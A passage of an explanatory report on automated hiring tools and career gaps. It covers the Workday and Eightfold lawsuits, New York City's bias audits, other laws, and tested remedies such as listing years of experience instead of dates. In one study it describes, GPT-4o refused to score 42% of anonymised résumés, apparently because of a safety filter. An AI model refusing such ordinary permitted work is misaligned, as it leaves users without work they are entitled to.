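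Career gaps became part of the case in March 2026. That month, Lin ruled that applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, HR Dive reports. In the same order, she dismissed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint didn't explain how the software disadvantaged people like her. The plaintiffs then rewrote the complaint to allege that Workday's tools use information that often goes with such conditions, including interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that look like treatment and recovery.

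Lin allowed the rewritten claim on 22 June. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she refused to dismiss the claim that the software weeds people out through "proxy indicators" of disability such as employment gaps. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday had made the narrower objection that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add this theory, and Lin found that her earlier order allowed it. She didn't rule that a career gap is a proxy for disability, or that Workday's tools use gaps.

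The judge also let claims under California law proceed for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim.

The next big decision is how large the case can be. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says would take in millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, since each customer decides whether to switch the features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because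 the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications end that way whatever software the employer uses. If a tool halved someone's callback rate from 5% to 2.5%, the share of unsuccessful applications would rise only from 95% to 97.5%, and a list of rejections wouldn't reveal the difference. A proper test would compare callback rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

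Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and none has established which of the 15,000 the software scored. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

### Eightfold and the hidden score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold, whose employees wrote the favourable study of its own Match Score. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), they argue that the company's assessments of applicants are consumer reports, a claim that doesn't involve discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is best known for regulating credit checks, but it also covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a company supplies for employment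 decisions.

According to the complaint, Eightfold combines application materials with information from outside sources such as LinkedIn, then scores each person from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". If those scores are consumer reports, Eightfold must make certain disclosures and let applicants see and correct what it reports about them, and the plaintiffs say it does neither.

According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove that the algorithm was biased, only that Eightfold compiled such reports without following the required procedures. Damages range from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For 100,000 applicants with one such violation each, damages would total between $10 million and $100 million.

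Eightfold says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The dispute is largely about whether Eightfold sells employers a tool for analysing their own applicants or a report it has assembled about them. The complaint cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said a company that builds scores partly from other customers' data or public sources could count as a consumer reporting agency. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so it will carry less weight.

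If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find and correct mistakes that software makes in reading their careers. A temp could discover that a parser had split her three years of bookkeeping into six short jobs, and a veteran could correct a mistranslated job title. But a right to correct errors would not help with a gap that the software has recorded accurately.

### New York City's audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the output does so only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters merely consult a ranking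 alongside other information may decide that the law doesn't apply.

Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

For a tool that passes or fails people, the auditor publishes the adverse impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score, the one in the middle of all the applicants, and then calculates:

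scoring rate = people in the group scoring above the median / all people in the group

The published ratio is each group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

Such an audit can miss even a total ban on people with career gaps. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a gap and passes half of everyone else:

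| Applicants | Applied | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a gap | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Men with a gap | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Women without a gap | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Women with a gap | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The tool passes 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, so the published ratio is 1.0. The ratio would be the same if the table showed military service instead of gaps.

If instead 50 of the men and 150 of the women had gaps, 45% of men and 35% of women would pass, and the ratio would fall to 0.78. The audit would show that women did worse, but not that gaps were the reason. To find the penalty, an auditor would need to record who has a gap and calculate a separate ratio for those applicants. The city bans hiring discrimination against caregivers, unemployed people and service members, but doesn't ask auditors to count any of them.

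The city's audit requirement does not cover the simplest gap filters, such as a six-month limit that a recruiter types in. The rules apply only to techniques in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't check that decision.

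The city has done little checking of its own. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain.

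### Other laws in December 2026

Illinois has the state law most useful to caregivers. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and required them to tell people when they use it. The state also protects family responsibilities and military status, so a parent or reservist may be able to challenge a screening model for its effects without showing that anyone meant to exclude them. Illinois doesn't require audits, so they would have to find the evidence themselves.

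California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since 1 October 2025. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which could help an applicant prove what a filter did. From 1 January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require many larger businesses to tell applicants when software makes significant decisions about them. Another bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's signature in September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. It concerns firing and discipline, not hiring.

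Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and proposals to rewrite it continued afterward, so the original text is a poor guide to applicants' protections. In Connecticut, Mills reports, employers have been unable since 1 October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming AI, though this helps only applicants who already have a claim.

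The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, check their training data and design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

European data-protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking of applicants that recruiters rarely question, even though a person makes the final choice.

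British law resembles American law before the federal retreat. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The act also protects people from unfavourable treatment because of something resulting from a disability, which could include a career gap for medical treatment. An employer has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. Caring for a relative and having served in the forces are not protected characteristics.

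Britain loosened its limits on fully automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still challenge a significant automated decision and have a person reconsider it. A parent returning to work could use that right to explain her career gap to a recruiter, if the employer tells her that software rejected her.

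## Which changes reduce the penalty for an unusual career?

Listing years of experience instead of employment dates is the best-tested change, and it raised applicants' callbacks in a large British field experiment. Dropping degree requirements has barely changed whom companies hire. Removing names from résumés stops them from affecting a language model's output, but telling the model to ignore them does little. Switching off gap filters, filtering on skills and running return-to-work programmes are all recommended, but no known trial has measured how any of them affects hiring.

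### Years instead of dates

Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, tested résumés that give the length of each job, such as "4 years", instead of its dates, such as "January 2013 to January 2017". Between October 2019 and March 2020, they applied to 9,022 British vacancies in eight occupations, from warehouse operative to software engineer. The applicant was always a fictitious mother called Sarah Smith, who had nine years' experience in two jobs. Each employer received one of four versions, chosen at random. Two showed a current gap of two and a half years, one showed her still in work, and one gave only durations.

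Nicks, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention*, report these results from the same experiment, adjusted for location and working hours:

| Résumé version | Any positive reply | Interview or job offer | Other next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no explanation | 32.9% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Gap, explained by childcare | 32.8% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
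| Still employed | 35.0% | 17.8% | 17.1% |
| Years instead of dates | 37.7% | 17.9% | 19.8% |

Replacing employment dates with the number of years worked raised the rate of positive replies by 4.8 percentage points compared with an unexplained gap, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the increase came from "other next steps", such as a request for a phone call, a test or a question about when the applicant could start. Interviews and offers rose by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Some employers may have been calling to ask for the missing dates. Such a call could still help a returning parent, who could explain the gap in conversation.

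The experiment found no clear penalty for the gap itself. The employed applicant did 2.0 points better than the one with an unexplained gap, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost five. Sarah Smith was about to move to the employer's area, so employers may have worried that she would be slow to leave her current job. Weisshaar's American experiment found a far larger penalty, and nobody has tested the years format in a market where the penalty is that large.

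In the trial, explaining the gap made no difference overall, although the British government was advising people returning to work to do it. The government began reviewing that advice after the trial.

Although gaps hardly mattered, the years format, which shows durations instead of dates, still helped. Kristal and colleagues think this is because it draws attention to how much experience the applicant has. In an online experiment, 761 full-time employees each saw a résumé with ten years' experience and no gap. Those who saw durations later recalled 9.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for those who saw dates, and they rated the applicant about 2 points higher out of 100. The effect was similar for applicants with 5 and 15 years' experience. An earlier pilot found no sign that the format seemed novel or easier to read.

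If this explanation is right, the format could help almost anyone with a solid work history and would give people with gaps no special advantage. It is less certain that the format beats an unbroken record. The 2.8-point lead over the employed applicant was significant in the academic paper, but not in the full report after Nicks and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons.

### Would it get past the software?

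The experiment can't show whether the years format works with automated screening. The researchers skipped vacancies whose forms required employment dates. Their report gives the share of such vacancies as 1% in one passage and about 5% in another. They also skipped applications that asked for a lot of extra material, so they probably missed many of the long forms that big employers use.

If a parser finds no dates, the result depends on how the employer's rules treat an empty field. A rule that rejects gaps longer than six months might let the application through because there is no gap to measure, while a rule that requires work within the past year might reject it. Nicks and colleagues want job platforms to stop requiring dates and to add a template option for listing the number of years worked.

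A language model could infer a career gap from other details. If someone graduated in 2014, lists nine years of work and applies in 2026, three years are missing. No published test appears to show whether models make this inference or rate the applicant lower because of it. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* provides the nearest evidence, which is discouraging. It reports that rewriting résumés without changing the candidates' competence reversed many decisions, even when the models received input in the chat format they were built for.

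### Changing the employer's rules

Removing a gap filter is the most direct remedy, but recruiters may still not read or like the additional applications that get through. An employer could test whether removing it helps by switching the filter off for a random half of its vacancies and comparing interviews, hires and later performance.

The 2021 *Hidden Workers* report recommended replacing "negative" filters, which exclude people for what they lack, with "affirmative" ones that look for the skills a job needs. The distinction is partly a matter of wording, since selecting people with a degree is the same as rejecting people without one. It matters more whether the work requires the trait. For a payroll job, an employer could drop its rules about gaps and time in one role, and ask instead whether the applicant has run a monthly payroll and used the current tax rules. A returning parent who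 has taken a refresher course could then pass. But if the software recognises only one phrase for a skill, an affirmative filter will still reject people who describe it differently, including veterans whose job titles need translating into civilian terms.

Dropping degree requirements is the only one of these changes with good data on actual hires. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) identified 11,300 roles (each one occupation at one employer) for which large US firms had stopped asking for a degree since 2014. They used workers' online career histories to compare hiring before and after the change, with similar roles at other firms as a check. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

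Only 3.6% of roles had dropped the requirement, so the effect on the whole labour market was tiny:

0.036 × 0.035 × 77 million hires a year = about 97,000 hires

That is fewer than one hire in 700. Sigelman and colleagues found that 45% of the firms hardly changed their hiring, and another 18% changed it briefly and then reverted. The remaining 37% accounted for nearly all the increase. The researchers sorted firms by their results, so chance probably put some firms in the wrong group.

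At the firms that changed most, 58% of the people hired without degrees stayed for two years, compared with 48% of their colleagues with degrees. This retention saves employers money, but graduates may have left more often because they had more chances to, and the figures don't measure who did the job better.

A job advert is easy to edit, but the manager choosing between two finalists may still prefer the graduate. Later evidence fits that explanation. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a 2026 Gallup survey of 2,000 US employers, in which 23% had dropped degree requirements for some roles, yet 76% preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree even when the job didn't require one. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a study of more than 1,000 large employers, found that dropping degree requirements was associated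 with a rise of only 2 percentage points in the share of hires holding certificates or similar credentials. The 2-point figure doesn't update the 3.5-point figure, because someone can hold both a certificate and a degree.

Degree requirements are also becoming more common again. In November 2025, 19.3% of US jobs required at least a bachelor's degree, up from 16.6% two years earlier, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Where Do College Degrees Still Matter in a “Skills-First” Job Market?* (2026). Part of that rise may be because employers were hiring for a different mix of occupations.

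A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the job advert from the effect of the recruiter. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists one in which about 10,000 jobseekers see adverts that require a degree, don't mention a degree, or welcome other routes to the skills. About 500 recruiters then judge applicants, with the wording of the advert varied at random. The registry marked the trial as completed in June 2026, but the entry gives no results.

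Return-to-work programmes have even less evidence behind them. Many are "returnships", paid placements for people coming back from a career break. The *Returners email trial report* describes a British trial of emails encouraging employers to hire returners, but the trial measured whether employers opened the email, clicked on a link and spent time on the web page, not whether they hired anyone. A programme's success rate wouldn't show whether it helped, because programmes pick promising people who might have found work anyway. An employer with more suitable applicants than places could allocate the places by lottery and follow both groups.

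### Removing information or telling a model to ignore it

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Japanese. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's names. On average, the models scored women 0.16 points higher.

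The researchers then told the models to disregard name and gender completely and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap was still 0.14 points, a change small enough to be chance. When they instead replaced the names with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared, as it had to, because the men's and women's résumés were then identical. GPT-4o also refused to score 42% of the résumés with the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter, so the team left GPT-4o out of that comparison. An employer who removed names without checking for refusals could leave a large share of applicants unscored.

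The study tested only one instruction, and another might work better. But it cites research in which small changes of wording shifted or reversed a model's bias, so an employer can't assume that an instruction that works in one prompt will work in another. Nobody appears to have tested an instruction to ignore career gaps.

Real résumés contain other clues to identity. *Beyond the Name* reports a test of nine open models on 620 invented résumés that had no names and listed the same language skills. The résumés differed only in a closing section on community work and interests, which gave clues to one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. The models identified the background 76% of the time overall and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

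This ability hardly affected the scores. On a 100-point scale, applicants from minority backgrounds scored within about 0.13 points of otherwise identical Anglo applicants. But most of the models shortlisted everyone, so the test could have missed a bias that appears only when places are scarce. Removing names still seems worthwhile, but an employer shouldn't treat the edited résumés as anonymous.

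Career gaps are harder to remove from a résumé than names, because deleting the dates also hides whether the applicant's skills are recent. If the job doesn't require recent experience, an employer can delete the dates before the model receives the résumé. Otherwise, asking the applicant directly about the skill gives better information than the length of a gap. Military job titles are part of the applicant's experience, so they need to be translated into civilian terms rather than deleted.

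### A paired test for gaps

Before choosing a remedy, an employer needs to know whether its software penalises gaps at all. It could make six versions of each of several real résumés, with the applicants' permission:

| Version | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | None | Baseline |
| Unexplained gap | Job and graduation dates moved 18 months earlier | Effect of the absence |
| Layoff | Same gap, plus "position eliminated" | Comparison for childcare |
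| Childcare | Same gap, plus "career break for childcare" | Effect of the reason |
| Years | Durations instead of dates | Whether hiding the gap helps |
| Missing skill | No gap, but one required skill removed | Whether the software detects a real weakness |

Moving all the dates makes the applicant look slightly older. For veterans, a similar pair of résumés would list the same duties and differ only in the title, "warehouse supervisor" on one and "supply sergeant" on the other.

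The tester would put one version of the résumé at a time into a pool of real applications, run the pool through the employer's own parser, rules and instructions, and record whether that version ranks above the point where recruiters stop reading. Asking a model to choose between two versions would be a mistake. Seven of the nine models in *Beyond the Name* rated at least 94% of pairs as ties when ties were allowed, so a forced choice mostly reflects things like the order of the résumés.

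*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs of profiles for each vacancy. With 500 vacancies, that design gives 2,000 pairs. Suppose only the continuous version passes in 6% of them, only the gap version passes in 3%, and both get the same result in the rest. The penalty and its margin of error are:

penalty = 6% − 3% = 3 percentage points

margin = 1.96 × √((0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03²) / 2,000) = 1.3 percentage points

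The true penalty would probably lie between 1.7 and 4.3 points. With only 300 pairs, the range would include zero. The formula treats every pair as independent, but pairs sent to the same vacancy tend to get similar results, so the real margin would be a little wider.

Writing matched résumés by hand takes a lot of work, and the employer would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor retrained its model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes using one program to generate the résumés and measure the differences in results. Such a test can show that a penalty exists, but the employer still has to decide whether the job justifies it.

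### If employers can't see gaps, will they guess?

Hiding a signal may lead employers to judge people by their group instead. Economists have raised this objection to "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Suppose an employer believes that 30% of applicants without a gap are qualified but only 5% of those with one, and knows that 10% of men and 30% of women have gaps. If it can't see the gaps, its best guesses are:

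men: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%

women: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%

The employer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is qualified falls from 30% to 22.5% for a woman who never stopped working and rises from 5% to 27.5% for a man with a gap. Acting on these estimates would be sex discrimination, but it would be harder to detect than a gap filter. The problem shrinks if the employer thinks less badly of gaps: if it believed that 25% of people with gaps were qualified, its estimates would be 29.5% for men and 28.5% for women.

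In the British experiment, every application came from a woman who was recognisably a mother, so employers could have guessed that missing dates hid a gap, but the version without dates still did best. In the online experiment, the format's benefit didn't differ clearly between men and women. But few of Sarah Smith's rivals are likely to have left out their dates. If the format caught on mainly among people with gaps, employers would learn to read missing dates as a sign of a gap. An employer can prevent that by asking every applicant for the number of years in each job instead of dates. Kristal and colleagues expect wide adoption to make hiring fairer, but leave testing this to future research.
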